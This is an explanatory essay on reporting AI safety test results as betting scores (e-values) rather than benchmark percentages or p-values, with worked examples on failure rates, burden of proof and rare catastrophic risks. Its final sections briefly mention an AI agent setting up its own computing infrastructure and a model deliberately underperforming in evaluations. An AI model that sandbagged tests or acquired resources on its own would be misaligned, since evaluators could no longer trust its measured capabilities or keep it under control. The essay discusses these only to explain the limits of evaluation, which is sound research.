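# Reporting evidence about AI safety as the result of a bet

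## What does it mean to report a safety test as a bet?

Testing by betting is a way of reporting statistical evidence. Someone makes a claim that implies probabilities, a tester bets against it at odds that would be fair if the claim were true, and the tester reports the factor by which the bet multiplied their money. In *Testing by betting*, Glenn Shafer (2021) proposed this as a simpler replacement for the p-value, which most scientific papers use to report evidence. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) builds on the idea to audit AI systems.

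In a typical AI safety test, an auditor runs the system on a set of prompts and records how often it does something counted as unsafe, such as helping with a weapon or obeying an instruction hidden in a web page. The share of such cases is the failure rate. Someone then has to explain the result to regulators or newspaper readers, and can describe the same count in several quite different ways.

### One evaluation, three reports

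Take an invented case. A developer claims that its model fails on at most 1% of prompts of a certain kind. An outside tester draws 300 such prompts at random, runs them and sees 9 failures. She could publish any of these:

- "The model is 97% safe."
- "Under the developer's claim, p is about 0.004."
- "A $1 bet against the developer's claim became about $52."

All three statements are calculated correctly from the same 9 failures. But the first sounds like a good exam grade, the second means little to a reader who hasn't taken a statistics course, and the third sounds like a disaster for the developer.

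The developer's statement is the claim under test, which textbooks call the null hypothesis. It has to be specific enough that some test results would count against it. If the developer says the model fails on at most 1% of prompts, we expect about 3 failures or fewer in 300 prompts, so 9 would be evidence against the claim. "Our model is safe" would be useless as a claim under test because no particular number of failures contradicts it.

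The 97% is a benchmark score, which is the percentage, or sometimes the average, that a system obtains on a fixed set of test cases. It leaves out the developer's claim, so a reader who does not know that the developer promised 99% cannot tell that the model failed three times as often as promised. It also leaves out the size of the test. Three failures in 100 prompts would also give 97%, but they would be much weaker evidence against the claim. The p-value would be about 0.08, and the same kind of bet would have ended at less than $4.

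Developers mostly report safety as a percentage. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for that model, gives the model's resistance to one kind of prompt injection (malicious instructions planted in material that the model reads) as 99.79%, up from 96.23%. The failure rate therefore fell eighteenfold, from 3.77% to 0.21%, which is easy to miss when both scores are so close to 100%. Anthropic likewise reports "harmless response rates" on harmful requests for its model Claude Opus 5. OpenAI does put 95% confidence intervals around one set of results. It also warns that the error rates on its hardest conversations do not represent average traffic, because it built that test around cases its existing models handled badly. A reader may therefore mistake the percentage for an estimate of how often the model misbehaves in ordinary use.

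A p-value is the probability of getting data at least as extreme as those observed if the claim under test were true. Etz, in *What does the ASA statement on p-values mean for psychology?*, quotes the American Statistical Association's more formal version, which adds that the probability holds "under a specified statistical model". Here, if the model failed on exactly 1% of prompts, 9 or more failures would occur in about 4 of every 1,000 tests like this one. That figure includes the probability of 10 failures, 11 failures and every worse result, none of which happened.

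Reading 0.004 as a 0.4% chance that the developer is right is a mistake common enough that the association warns against it in one of the six principles listed in Retraction Watch's *We're using a common statistical test all wrong* (2016). The p-value also doesn't measure the size of the problem. About 770 failures in 70,000 prompts, a failure rate of 1.1%, would produce much the same p-value as 9 in 300, and a regulator would presumably care whether a model barely misses its promise or misses it by a factor of three.

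Before running the prompts, the tester staked $1 on a bet that would be fair if the failure rate were exactly 1%, and no better than fair if it were lower. She chose a bet that would do well if the true rate were around 3%. After nine failures, the bet was worth about $52, calculated from only the two rates and the numbers of prompts and failures. The **betting score**, technically called an "e-value", is the factor by which a bet that is fair or unfavourable under the claim multiplied the money staked, in this case 52. Bets like this one do not make money on average if the developer is right, so a large score means that either the claim is wrong or the tester got lucky.

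The statement "a $1 bet became $52" is less informative than it appears unless readers also know what the bet was. A tester who had bet on a failure rate of 10% would have lost nearly the whole dollar on the same 9 failures in 300, because that result fits 1% badly but fits 10% far worse. Her loss would not show that the developer's 1% claim was right. Shafer notes that a low score may only mean that the next tester should try a rather different bet.

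### None of them is the probability that the system is safe

Most readers want to know how likely the developer's claim is to be true, but neither the betting score, the p-value nor the benchmark score gives that probability. Take a simplified case in which the failure rate can only be 1% or 3%. A reader who starts out thinking the two equally likely should, after the test, put the odds at 52 to 1 against the developer. Another reader, who has watched this developer keep its promises for years, starts at 100 to 1 in its favour and should still lean towards it after the same test, at nearly 2 to 1. The betting score gives how far both readers should move, but their final odds also depend on where they started, which none of the three figures includes.

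A second gap lies between the test prompts and real use. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) reviewed 373 studies of AI evaluation and safety in *EvalSafetyGap* and concluded that safety metrics can improve while the property they are meant to measure remains uncertain. They argue against collapsing different kinds of evidence into a single safety score. A betting score is also a single number, and since betting only changes how the evidence from a test is stated, it can't correct flaws in the test. If the 300 prompts don't resemble anything users type, or if the grader misses half of the failures, the $52 is as misleading as the 97%.

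### Where the proposal comes from

Shafer, a statistician at Rutgers University, presented his paper to the Royal Statistical Society in September 2020. The society's journal published it the next year with comments from about two dozen colleagues and a long reply. Shafer opens the paper by complaining that the p-value is "too complicated for effective communication to a wide audience". The 300 prompts illustrate his explanation of what makes it complicated.

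An ordinary significance test is already a bet. The tester names a set of results in advance, and she wins if the outcome falls in that set and loses her stake otherwise. Suppose she had named "9 or more failures". Under the developer's claim, that result has a probability of about 0.0036, so a fair bet on it pays nearly $280 for $1. To get a p-value, however, she saw 9 failures first and then worked out which bet would have just succeeded. Shafer says that pretending to have known the outcome "would be cheating". He calls a betting score simpler because it reports one bet that somebody actually made, while a p-value is based on a whole family of bets, one for each possible cut-off, with the choice among them made afterwards.

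Nobody needs to risk real money to report a test as a bet. The score is a ratio, so a stake of one cent or of play money gives the same 52, and Shafer says that he bets "merely to make a point". His Rutgers colleague Harry Crane objected in the published discussion that a fictitious bet has no point. Gamblers call a bet that one can win but not lose a "freeroll", and Crane thinks scientists already have one, since they get the credit for striking results while society suffers the harm from wrong ones. He seems right about incentives, because a tester who loses play money loses nothing. But his objection is a reason to make testers answer for their mistakes, and it doesn't change what the 52 means.

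The tester must declare the bet before anyone reveals the outcome. If she looks at the 9 failures first and then announces that she would have backed 3%, she has no score, even if she does the arithmetic honestly. In the invented case, a reader has particular reason to doubt that she met this condition, because 3% is exactly the rate she later observed. The reader would want to see a dated, written record of the bet.

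Shafer suggests that multiplying one's money by 5 might merit attention and that multiplying it by 100 or 1,000 might count as conclusive. On that scale, the $52 is serious but not conclusive evidence against the developer. These thresholds are one statistician's suggestions and don't follow from the mathematics.

### Two claims that need separate tests

Shafer's case for betting contains two claims, and it helps to pull them apart because different evidence bears on each.

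One advantage of reporting a test as a bet is that **bets are easier to understand**. Shafer calls simplicity the strongest argument for betting scores and thinks they are simple enough for newspapers. In his reply to the discussion, he imagines telling teenagers about a test of their weather app. In one version, he bet against the app's rain forecasts for a year and turned $1 into $10. In the other, he built a statistical model, which gave errors as large as the app's only a 1 in 100 chance. He asks which report a teenager could repeat to a classmate.

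The first report is surely easier to repeat accurately, but the comparison is a little unfair, because the second has to include the caveat "if his model is right", while the first leaves out how he chose his bets. A teenager could also repeat "$1 became $10" perfectly and still believe that it means a 90% chance that the app is bad.

Shafer's colleagues disagreed about whether betting language makes results easier to understand. Christine Chai of Microsoft welcomed the idea, having often heard the advice to keep p-values out of presentations entirely. But she explained it by saying that stronger evidence makes people willing to bet more money, whereas the score measures what a bet returned, not how much anyone would stake. If a sympathetic professional can confuse the two, lay readers probably can too. Philip Dawid liked the proposal but wondered whether betting language comes naturally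 to anyone besides racegoers and poker players. Barbara Osimani did not think it was any easier to understand than the standard methods. Christian Hennig judged that Shafer's paper fails at its core aim of better communication, partly because many people are uncomfortable or unfamiliar with betting and some have a gambling problem.

All of this is opinion from people who know too much statistics to represent the public. Participants in the meeting's live chat asked for experiments, and Shafer reports that one discussant, Judith ter Schure, promised to think about how to design them. Since then, no published experiment seems to have given betting scores to lay readers. The nearest evidence comes from studies of the likelihood ratio, a closely related measure of how many times more probable the data are under one hypothesis than under another.

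The other claim is that **bets are harder to overstate**. Everybody knows that a long shot sometimes wins. On this view, a reader who hears that a bet paid 52 to 1 will keep the possibility of luck in mind, whereas "p is about 0.004" sounds scientifically final. Shafer (2026) restates the case in *On the nineteenth-century origins of significance testing and p-hacking*, a paper first circulated in 2019 and revised in October 2026. He names two "obvious advantages" of betting, and both fall under this claim. The language of betting makes it clear that the tester must state the bet in advance, since "no one is impressed" by a winning bet identified afterwards. It also reminds readers that uncertainty remains.

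That argument relies heavily on "no one." It is a factual question whether readers discount a bet that someone picked after the event, and whether they remember luck when the number is large. Testers' ability to get away with placing ten bets and publishing the best one depends on what outsiders can check. One claim could easily be true and the other false. A report of "$1 became $52" might be very easy to understand and just as easy to inflate, especially in a headline.

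The history in the 2026 paper makes the second claim harder to accept without evidence. Shafer shows that statisticians were already searching data for striking differences in the 19th century, long before the terms "p-value" and "statistical significance" came into use. In 1843 the French mathematician Augustin Cournot complained that his contemporaries kept dividing up birth records by season, birth order, or legitimacy until some group showed an unusual ratio of boys to girls, and that the public never saw how many divisions they had tried. Shafer concludes that superficial changes in terminology will not cure such abuses. If an AI developer can run many tests in private and publish the one that suits it, calling the result a bet will not help either, unless someone outside the company can see which bets it placed.

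## How is the bet built and scored, and what does it guarantee?

The $52 in the invented test comes from repeating one small bet 300 times. If the model fails on exactly 1% of prompts, fair odds against a failure on the next prompt are 99 to 1. Before each prompt, the tester stakes about 2% of her money on a failure at those odds. If the model passes, she loses the stake, and each dollar she had becomes about 98 cents. If it fails, she wins 99 times the stake, and each dollar she had becomes $3.

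She starts with $1 and always bets from her running total, so the results multiply. The exact factor for a pass is 0.97/0.99, and 9 failures with 291 passes give

3⁹ × (0.97/0.99)²⁹¹ ≈ 19,683 × 0.002635 ≈ 52.

The nine failures alone would have made her $19,683. The passes alone would have left her with a quarter of a cent.

### What makes the bet fair

A bet is fair if its average payoff equals its price. At a failure rate of exactly 1%, each dollar becomes $3 with probability 0.01 and about $0.98 with probability 0.99. The average payoff is $0.03 + $0.97, which is exactly $1.

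But the developer claimed *at most* 1%, so the bet mustn't favour the tester at any lower rate either, and it doesn't. At a true rate of 0.5%, the average payoff per dollar falls to about $0.99, and her average wealth after 300 prompts would be about 5 cents. Ramdas and Wang prove this more generally in their textbook *Hypothesis Testing with E-values* (2025). If higher outcomes are always stronger evidence of higher rates, as they are when one counts failures, a bet that is fair at the top of the claimed range is fair or unfavourable to the tester everywhere below it.

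The formal definition asks for little more than this. Chugg, Ramdas and Grünwald (2026), in *E-values as statistical evidence*, define a betting score as a payoff E, bought for $1, that meets two conditions:

- E is never negative, so the bettor cannot lose more than the dollar.
- The expected value of E is at most 1 under every probability distribution that the claim allows.

The definition does not require the bet to be clever. For example, a tester who bets none of her dollar has a valid betting score of 1 whatever the model does.

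### Every bet backs a rival

When a claim specifies a single distribution P, a bet against it implies a second distribution Q, which Shafer calls the implied alternative. The probability of each outcome under Q is its payoff multiplied by its probability under P. For the claim "each prompt fails with probability 0.01", this gives 3 × 0.01 = 0.03 for a failure and (0.97/0.99) × 0.99 = 0.97 for a pass. The two products add up to 1 because the bet is fair. Q therefore describes a model that fails 3% of the time.

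Since Q is the payoff times P, the payoff is Q/P, which is a likelihood ratio. The $52 can therefore be understood without betting, as meaning that 9 failures in 300 are 52 times as probable at a failure rate of 3% as at 1%. Conversely, for any rival Q, Q/P is a fair bet against P. Even a tester who says she has no particular alternative in mind has bet on one, and anyone who knows her payoffs can work out which.

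The table shows what four testers would have made from the same 300 prompts by betting against the 1% claim. The last column is the score each could reasonably have hoped for if her own rate had been true.

| Rate backed | A failure multiplies wealth by | A pass multiplies wealth by | Wealth after 9 failures in 300 | Implied target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2 | 0.990 | $27 | 3.2 |
| 3% | 3 | 0.980 | $52 | 52 |
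| 5% | 5 | 0.960 | $12 | about 240,000 |
| 10% | 10 | 0.909 | $0.0009 | about 7 × 10¹⁸ |

The tester who backed 10% had to stake about 9% of her money on every prompt. Her money grew tenfold on nine prompts, but that could not make up for losing about 9% on each of the other 291. The reciprocal of her $0.0009 is about 1,100, which means that the data are about 1,100 times as probable at 1% as at 10%. That is strong evidence against 10%, but it does not affect the comparison between 1% and 3%.

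Chugg and colleagues count a low score in the claim's favour only if the bet would still be fair with the two hypotheses swapped and the rival is something one could seriously believe about the world. They illustrate the need for the second condition with file compression. Suppose the claim is that a string of 1,000 bits came from fair coin flips, and a program such as zip compresses it to 980. The 20 bits saved correspond to a betting score of 2²⁰, or about a million, against the claim. The implied rival is a strange distribution built from zip's code lengths. Nobody thinks that distribution produced the string, so the score is excellent evidence against fair coins without being evidence for the rival.

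A tester rarely knows which rate to back, but she can hedge by splitting her money across several. If she had put 25 cents on each of the four rates in the table, she would have finished with about $23. If she had spread her dollar evenly over every rate from 1% to 100%, she would have finished with $1.30, because most of the money would have gone on rates that nobody finds plausible. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) calls this hedge the method of mixtures. It also describes a "plug-in" method, in which the tester estimates the rate from the prompts so far and backs that estimate on the next one. Both methods are legitimate because she places each bet before she sees its outcome.

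The $52 is the most that betting on any single rate could have earned, because the rate chosen, 3%, was also the observed rate. A tester with no inside knowledge would usually have ended with less, perhaps much less, from the same nine failures.

### Why she stakes 2% and not everything

Suppose the tester is right and the model does fail 3% of the time. The bet with the highest average payoff is then a terrible test. It puts all her money on a failure every time, which Ramdas and colleagues call "betting the farm". Each dollar becomes $100 with probability 0.03 and nothing otherwise, so her money triples on average with each prompt, but she has a 97% chance of going bankrupt on the first one. Her wealth then stays at zero, however many times the model fails later.

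John L. Kelly Jr. gave the standard answer in 1956. Wealth is a product of many factors, and Shafer quotes Kelly as saying that it is "the logarithm which is additive in repeated bets". Each failure adds 1.10 to the logarithm of the tester's wealth, and each pass subtracts 0.020. The law of large numbers applies to sums, so over a long test the average change in the logarithm per prompt approaches its expected value. If the true failure rate is 3%, the expected change is 0.03 × 1.0986 − 0.97 × 0.0204, or about 0.013. Her money then grows by about 1.3% per prompt and doubles roughly every 53 prompts.

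By Gibbs's inequality, a standard result, one maximises the expected logarithm of the money by betting Q/P, where Q is what one actually believes. No other bet against this model makes the money grow faster in the long run. The 2% stake follows from this result. It makes the money grow fastest for someone who thinks the failure rate is 3%, and anyone who stakes more is betting as if the rate were higher.

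The same calculation can be made before the test, and Shafer calls the result the **implied target**. It is the exponential of the score's expected logarithm under the implied alternative. Here the expected logarithm is 300 × 0.01316 ≈ 3.95, so the target is e^3.95, or about 52. The target equals the actual score only because the tester happened to bet on the rate that was later observed.

In a real test the two would differ. The tester who backed 5% hoped for about 240,000 but got 12, so her rival hypothesis looks doubtful even though she made money.

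Targets also help in planning a test. A tester who backs 3% against 1% needs about 228 prompts for a target of 20 and about 525 for a target of 1,000. With 100 prompts her target is below 4, so the test is probably not worth running.

Shafer uses targets to explain a case in which the p-value and the betting score disagree. Under the claim, a measurement has mean 0 and standard deviation 10. Under the rival hypothesis, the mean is 1. The measurement turns out to be 30. The p-value is 0.00135, which seems to favor the rival strongly, but the betting score is 1.34. The target was only 1.005, because a single measurement that noisy can hardly distinguish a mean of 0 from a mean of 1. Shafer concludes that the p-value is misleading, and it is if the mean must be either 0 or 1. But 30 fits both hypotheses badly, and a tester who had bet on a mean of 30 would have scored 90. The p-value reflects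 the poor fit with the claim, which a bet on a mean of 1 was not designed to detect.

An implied target is a typical result, and individual results vary widely around it. If the model's true failure rate is 3%, a second run of 300 prompts could easily produce 6 failures or 12. The tester would report $1.81 with 6 failures and about $1,490 with 12. If a newspaper ranked two models by such scores, the order would mostly be due to chance.

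### How often would luck alone do this?

Suppose the developer's claim is true and a thousand testers each run the same bet. Their average final wealth is expected to be at most $1, and nobody can finish below zero. If more than 1 in 20 were expected to finish with $20 or more, their money alone would push the expected average above $1. So the chance of reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20. More generally, by Markov's inequality, the chance that a betting score reaches 1/α when the claim is true is at most α. For $52, the limit is 1 in 52, or about 1.9%.

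The argument assumes only that the bet is fair, so it is very general but rather crude. The p-value for the same nine failures is about 0.004, roughly a fifth of Markov's limit. One divided by a betting score is always a valid p-value, but it is usually larger than one a statistician could design for the job. A regulator who demands a score of 20 is therefore asking for stronger evidence than a p-value of 0.05.

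Markov's inequality covers only a single check at the end. In 1939 the French mathematician Jean Ville proved that **if the claim is true, the chance that wealth *ever* reaches $20 is at most 1 in 20, however long the betting continues.** This holds even for a tester who quits the moment she has $20. Every bet she makes is fair or unfavourable given what has happened so far, and no rule for quitting can make a series of such bets profitable on average. Her average wealth when she quits is still at most $1, so Markov's argument applies to her too. Ville called the result the theorem of gamblers' ruin, because a gambler who starts with $1 and tries to win the casino's whole fortune will very probably fail.

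In this example the limit is fairly tight. Only a failure can take the tester's money past $20, and each failure triples it, so she must land between $20 and $60. The true chance of ever reaching $20 is therefore between 1 in 60 and 1 in 20.

Ville's inequality makes optional stopping safe. The tester may check her wealth after every prompt, stop early if the result is already clear, or ask for a bigger budget if more testing is needed. Ordinary p-values don't allow this. Ramdas and Wang point out that someone who recalculates a p-value after each observation, and stops as soon as it drops below 0.05, will typically reach that point eventually even when the claim is true. A record of wealth whose guarantee holds at every stopping time is called an e-process.

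Stopping early can greatly reduce the data a test needs. Ramdas and Wang compare two ways to test whether a coin is fair or lands heads 60% of the time, with error rates of about 5% in both directions. The best test with a fixed sample size needs 280 flips. A test that tracks the likelihood ratio, and stops when the ratio reaches 20 or falls to 0.05, needs about 139 on average.

The guarantee covers the tester's wealth at the moment she actually stops. As Shafer puts it, "we cannot pretend to have stopped before we actually did". If all nine failures had come first, she would have held $19,683 after nine prompts and could honestly have stopped and reported it. But she went on to 300 prompts, so she must report $52.

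It also requires every bet to be fair given all the earlier outcomes, and a badly assembled test set can break this condition without anyone noticing. Suppose the 300 prompts are 30 templates with 10 near-identical variants each, and the model either passes or fails all 10 variants of a template. A model that fails on exactly 1% of templates has a 26% chance of failing on at least one of the 30. One failed template produces 10 failures, which would turn the tester's dollar into about $159. She would therefore report overwhelming evidence against an honest developer in about a quarter of such tests. She can avoid this by betting once per template.

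### Claims that allow many distributions

Few safety claims specify one exact distribution, so the general rule is to imagine a separate game against each distribution the claim allows, all played on the same data, and to report the smallest wealth among them.

Suppose the developer had promised a failure rate of at most 2%. A tester who backed 3% would have $52 in her game against a rate of 1%, but only $1.94 in her game against 2%. She must report the smaller amount, because a true rate of 2% would also keep the promise. Under the original promise of at most 1%, her wealth is smallest in the game against 1%, so she can report the $52.

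Instead of actually playing infinitely many games, statisticians usually find a formula for the smallest wealth or, as with the failure counts, a single bet that is safe against the whole claim. Thinking in terms of many games matters most for very broad claims. Ramdas and colleagues note that for some of these, such as the claim that the order of the observations carries no information, whatever the truth is, no single bet on each new observation can make money. Even then, the smallest wealth over many games can grow.

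Many AI evaluations don't produce a simple pass or fail. A grader might instead score each response for harmfulness from 0 to 1, and the developer might claim that the average is at most some value μ. If X is the score of the next response, the tester can multiply her wealth by

1 + λ(X − μ),

where λ (lambda) sets how aggressively she bets. For μ = 0.05 and λ = 2, a harmless response multiplies her money by 0.9, a response scored 0.5 by 1.9, and a response scored 1 by 2.9. If the true average is at most μ, the expected factor is at most 1, whatever the shape of the distribution. She doesn't need to know whether harm comes as many mild lapses or a few terrible ones.

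She can choose any λ from 0 to 1/μ. If she chooses the maximum, which is 20 here, one perfectly harmless response would bankrupt her. She may also change λ as she goes, provided she sets it using only earlier responses. Ramdas and Wang suggest the value that would have made her money grow fastest so far. The pass-or-fail bet uses the same formula with μ = 0.01 and λ ≈ 2.02, where X is 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass.

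### From a score to an interval

A regulator may care more about the actual failure rate than about whether the developer's 1% is wrong. The regulator can use betting to estimate that rate too. For each possible rate, the regulator calculates how much a tester who backed 3% would have made by betting against it, then keeps every rate against which the tester would have made less than $20.

For 9 failures in 300, the surviving rates run from about 1.2% to 6.1%. Shafer calls this range a 20-warranty, meaning that either the true rate lies in it or the bettor has multiplied her money by at least 20. The 100-warranty from the same bets is wider, from about 0.9% to 7.0%. The developer's 1% falls outside the narrower range and inside the wider one because the score against it, 52, is above 20 but below 100.

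A conventional 95% confidence interval for the same data runs from about 1.4% to 5.6%. It is a little narrower, but its 95% guarantee holds only if the tester fixed the number of prompts in advance. The betting interval can be updated after every prompt, producing a series that statisticians call a *confidence sequence*. At the $20 threshold, there is at least a 95% chance that every interval in the series contains the true rate. A weakness of this simple version is that a tester who always backs 3% can never rule out 3%. In practice she would spread her money over many rates, so that the interval could narrow around the true rate, whatever it is.

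### Why valid scores don't always make a valid series

Even if each score in a series is valid, it does not follow that one can stop at any of them. A game with two tosses of a fair coin shows why.

Suppose a tester bets on a fair coin. After the first toss, score A pays $2 for heads and nothing for tails. After the second toss, score B pays $2 if the *first* toss was tails and nothing if it was heads. Each costs $1 and pays $1 on average, so each is a valid betting score. But if the tester stops after the first toss when it is heads, and otherwise stops after the second, the reported score is always 2 and she doubles her money every time.

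B is a new bet with a new dollar, not a continuation of A, and the tester reports whichever of the two did well. Chugg and colleagues warn that if a statistician designs the best possible score for 100 observations, then another for 101, and so on, the resulting series is not in general an e-process. An auditor who calculates a newly optimised score each week could make a similar mistake without intending to cheat.

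The standard repairs are to start each new bet with whatever money the last one left, as in the 300-prompt example, or to divide the original dollar among the planned looks in advance. If the tester puts 50 cents on A and 50 cents on B, she ends the coin game with exactly $1, so the game gives no evidence that the coin is unfair.

A second laboratory can also carry the winnings forward. If it decides to run fresh prompts after seeing the $52 and quadruples its money, the two tests together score 208. If it loses half its money, they score 26, and it must report that too. Multiplying scores is wrong when they come from the same data. If two graders each get 52 from the same 300 responses, multiplying their scores to get 2,704 would count the same failures twice. They can take the average instead, which is 52.

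## Should the bet be against "safe" or against "unsafe"?

So far the tester has bet against the developer's claim that its model fails on at most 1% of prompts. Suppose the 300 prompts had produced 5 failures instead of 9. Her $1 bet on a 3% failure rate would then have left her with 59 cents, and the developer could truthfully announce that an independent tester had bet against its safety claim and lost money. But the model would have failed on 1.7% of the prompts, more than the developer promised. A tester who had bet $1 on a 2% failure rate would have finished with $1.60.

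A betting score measures evidence *against* a claim, and the 59 cents supports the developer only as far as it passes the two tests that Chugg and colleagues set for low scores. The rival, a failure rate of 3%, is a serious hypothesis. Swapping the hypotheses turns the 59 cents into its reciprocal, $1.69. This reversed bet is fair or unfavourable to the bettor if the true failure rate is 3% or more. If the rate is 2%, the bet is too generous, because the bettor's money would grow by about 0.7% per prompt on average. The 59 cents is therefore weak evidence for 1% over 3% and no evidence against 2%. A developer who wants credit for safety needs someone to bet against the claim that its model is *unsafe*.

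### Who has to prove what

Suppose the claim under test is "this model fails on at least 1% of prompts". The tester now makes money when the model passes. If she stakes everything on a pass each time, each pass multiplies her money by 1/0.99, or about 1.01, and the first failure, however late, leaves her with $0. Starting with $1, she reaches $20 after 299 passes in a row.

She can protect herself by backing a failure rate of 0.2% instead of zero. A pass then multiplies her money by 0.998/0.99, about 1.008, and a failure divides it by five. After 500 clean prompts she holds about $56, while a tester who staked everything would hold about $152. If one of the 500 fails, she still has about $11 and the other tester has nothing. But this protection means she needs more clean prompts to reach $20: 373 if none fail, plus about 200 for each failure.

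*Conformal Selective Acting* (2026), which describes a way to control errors by language models, bets against a hypothesis labelled "unsafe". One of its theorems, called "no false certification", assumes that a setting which has become safe stays safe for the rest of the period. A change in the model or its users could make this assumption false.

The claim being bet against determines who must produce evidence and who benefits when there is little of it. In the table, a critic bets on 3% against "at most 1%", and the developer's tester bets on 0.2% against "at least 1%". Suppose a regulator treats $20 as proof.

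| Test record | Critic's $1 becomes | Developer's $1 becomes | Release if critics must prove danger? | Release if the developer must prove safety? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No test | $1 | $1 | Yes | No |
| 0 failures in 100 | $0.13 | $2.24 | Yes | No |
| 3 failures in 300 | $0.06 | $0.09 | Yes | No |
| 1 failure in 500 | $0.0001 | $11 | Yes | No |
| 0 failures in 500 | $0.00004 | $56 | Yes | Yes |
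| 9 failures in 300 | $52 | $0.000005 | No | No |

In four of the six rows, the decision depends entirely on who has the burden of proof. With 3 failures in 300, both sides lose most of their money, because the observed rate is exactly 1% and each side bet on a quite different rate. The first row probably matters most for policy, because if critics must prove danger, a developer can get its model released by neither testing it nor letting anyone else test it.

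The choice of bet also determines which error the guarantee limits. When the bet is against "at most 1%", a developer that keeps its promise has at most a 1 in 20 chance of facing a score of $20, but nothing limits the chance that a dangerous model gets through. When the bet is against "at least 1%", a model that fails that often has at most a 1 in 20 chance of clearance, but good models may have to wait. A model with a true failure rate of 0.2%, one fifth of the limit, has only a 47% chance of reaching $20 within 500 prompts. If it falls short, its developer would have to pay for a longer test.

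### The same problem in medicine

Drug researchers faced this difficulty decades ago. Suppose a company wants to show that its new drug works about as well as the old one. If it tests the claim "there is no difference" and finds no significant difference, the trial may simply have been too small to detect one. *What to make of non-inferiority and equivalence testing with a post-specified margin?* (2018) makes this point with the old saying "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence". The company would even have an incentive to run a small, sloppy trial.

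Medical statisticians therefore reverse the claim. In a non-inferiority trial, the company has to refute the claim that the new drug is worse than the old one by at least a stated margin. In an equivalence trial, the company must also refute the claim that the new drug's effect is larger by at least that margin. Betting against "fails on at least 1% of prompts" is a non-inferiority test with a margin of 1%.

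Someone has to choose that margin, and the choice is hard to defend. Koobs and Koning (2026), in *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins*, call this a longstanding problem, because the statistical guarantee covers only the margin that the analyst named. They propose reporting the smallest margin that the data can rule out. For 500 clean prompts, a tester who staked everything would have made at least:

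- $20 against any failure rate of 0.6% or more
- $100 against any rate of 0.92% or more
- $1,000 against any rate of 1.4% or more.

Readers can look at the whole list before deciding which line to rely on. Ordinary confidence limits don't allow this, because their guarantee depends on the analyst fixing the confidence level before seeing the data. Koobs and Koning show that betting scores still give a guarantee when the reader chooses the level after seeing the data, which is that the probability of error divided by the chosen level is at most 1 on average.

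Other statisticians object that a margin taken from the data can be used to explore but not to confirm anything, since it is chosen so that the data reject it. Koobs and Koning reply that decision-makers need a trustworthy upper limit on the effect more than a verdict on a margin that nobody can justify. That seems right for AI regulators, who rarely have a reason to care about 1% in particular. But somebody must still decide whether 0.6% is low enough, and it obviously isn't for help with a biological weapon.

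### Disasters too rare to sample

To reach $20 against "fails at least once in N trials", a tester needs about 3N clean trials, or about 3 million if N is a million. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model with a one-in-a-million failure rate and a million queries a day would produce about one harmful output every day. The 3 million clean trials, equal to three days of that traffic, would therefore only rule out a failure a day. Ruling out a failure a year would take three years of traffic, or more than a billion trials.

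Engineers who certify safety-critical software have long known this arithmetic. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini recall that requirements of fewer than one failure in a billion hours prompted their original paper on the subject around 1990. At that rate, reaching $20 would take 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years on one machine. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* reached the conclusion in its title partly because standard statistical methods require so much testing.

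AI developers have an advantage here, since they can run a chatbot millions of times in parallel. But the trials must be independent and resemble real use, and running more of them ensures neither. For example, 3 million variations on a few thousand templates are not 3 million independent trials.

Real users also include people who repeat a request many times. Angell and colleagues gave five small open models 313 harmful requests, without using jailbreaks. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once, always choosing the most likely next word, 1.6% of its answers were harmful. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers per request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. A tester who runs each prompt once can fairly measure the risk from ordinary users, but her score barely measures the risk from someone willing to ask for bomb instructions 10,000 times. To measure that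 risk, she should count the whole series of attempts as one trial.

Two ways to get more out of fewer trials are available, and both require further assumptions. One is importance sampling. Angell and colleagues altered the model's internal activations to make an unsafe version, sampled answers from it, and weighted each harmful answer according to how likely the original model was to produce it. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. However, the comparison used 10,000 ordinary samples per request, which is far too few to confirm a one-in-a-million risk. A tester who wanted to bet on such estimates would also need an upper bound on the weights. Otherwise a single answer she never drew could account for most of the risk, and no number of harmless samples would rule that out.

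The other way is to split a disaster into steps. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) consider an AI agent that must pass several milestones to complete a dangerous task, such as setting up its own computing infrastructure. Evaluators start the agent at each milestone and see whether it reaches the next. Suppose there are four milestones and the agent fails all ten attempts at each. If its chance of success is the same at every milestone, the 40 failures rule out a chance above about 9%, at the 97.5% confidence level. The probability of four successes in a row would then be at most 6 in 100,000.

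How much reassurance this gives depends on how much progress the agent loses when it fails. If every failure sends it back to the start, the 40 results support a completion risk of at most 1% for up to 169 attempts in deployment, but if it keeps its progress, they support that limit for only 10 attempts.

The calculation also assumes that the agent's chance of success at a milestone never exceeds the tested chance, whatever has happened before. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues stress that the test does not check this assumption, and they show how it could be false. Suppose that in 9% of campaigns some hidden circumstance, perhaps a leaked password, lets the agent succeed at everything. The average success rate at each milestone would still be 9%, but the chance of completing all four would also be 9%, about 1,500 times the calculated limit.

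### What experts have to argue

Many catastrophic risks can't be sampled even in principle. Nobody can run 3 million trials of whether a model's release leads to an engineered pandemic. Evaluators instead give the model proxy tasks, such as troubleshooting a laboratory procedure, and reason that a model that can't do these can't do the dangerous thing either. A tester can bet on the proxy tasks, but nobody can observe how often the inference from proxy to catastrophe fails, so experts have to argue for that inference.

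Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, list what such an argument has to establish. The evaluators must have thought of all the relevant ways the model could cause harm. Success at the proxy task must be necessary for success at the dangerous one. The evaluators must also have measured the model's best performance, which they may have failed to do if they missed a useful technique or the model deliberately underperformed. Barnett and Thiergart think developers may be able to justify these assumptions for misuse by people, but they see no way to do so at present for AI systems that act on their own, partly because such a system might find a route to harm that humans have not considered.

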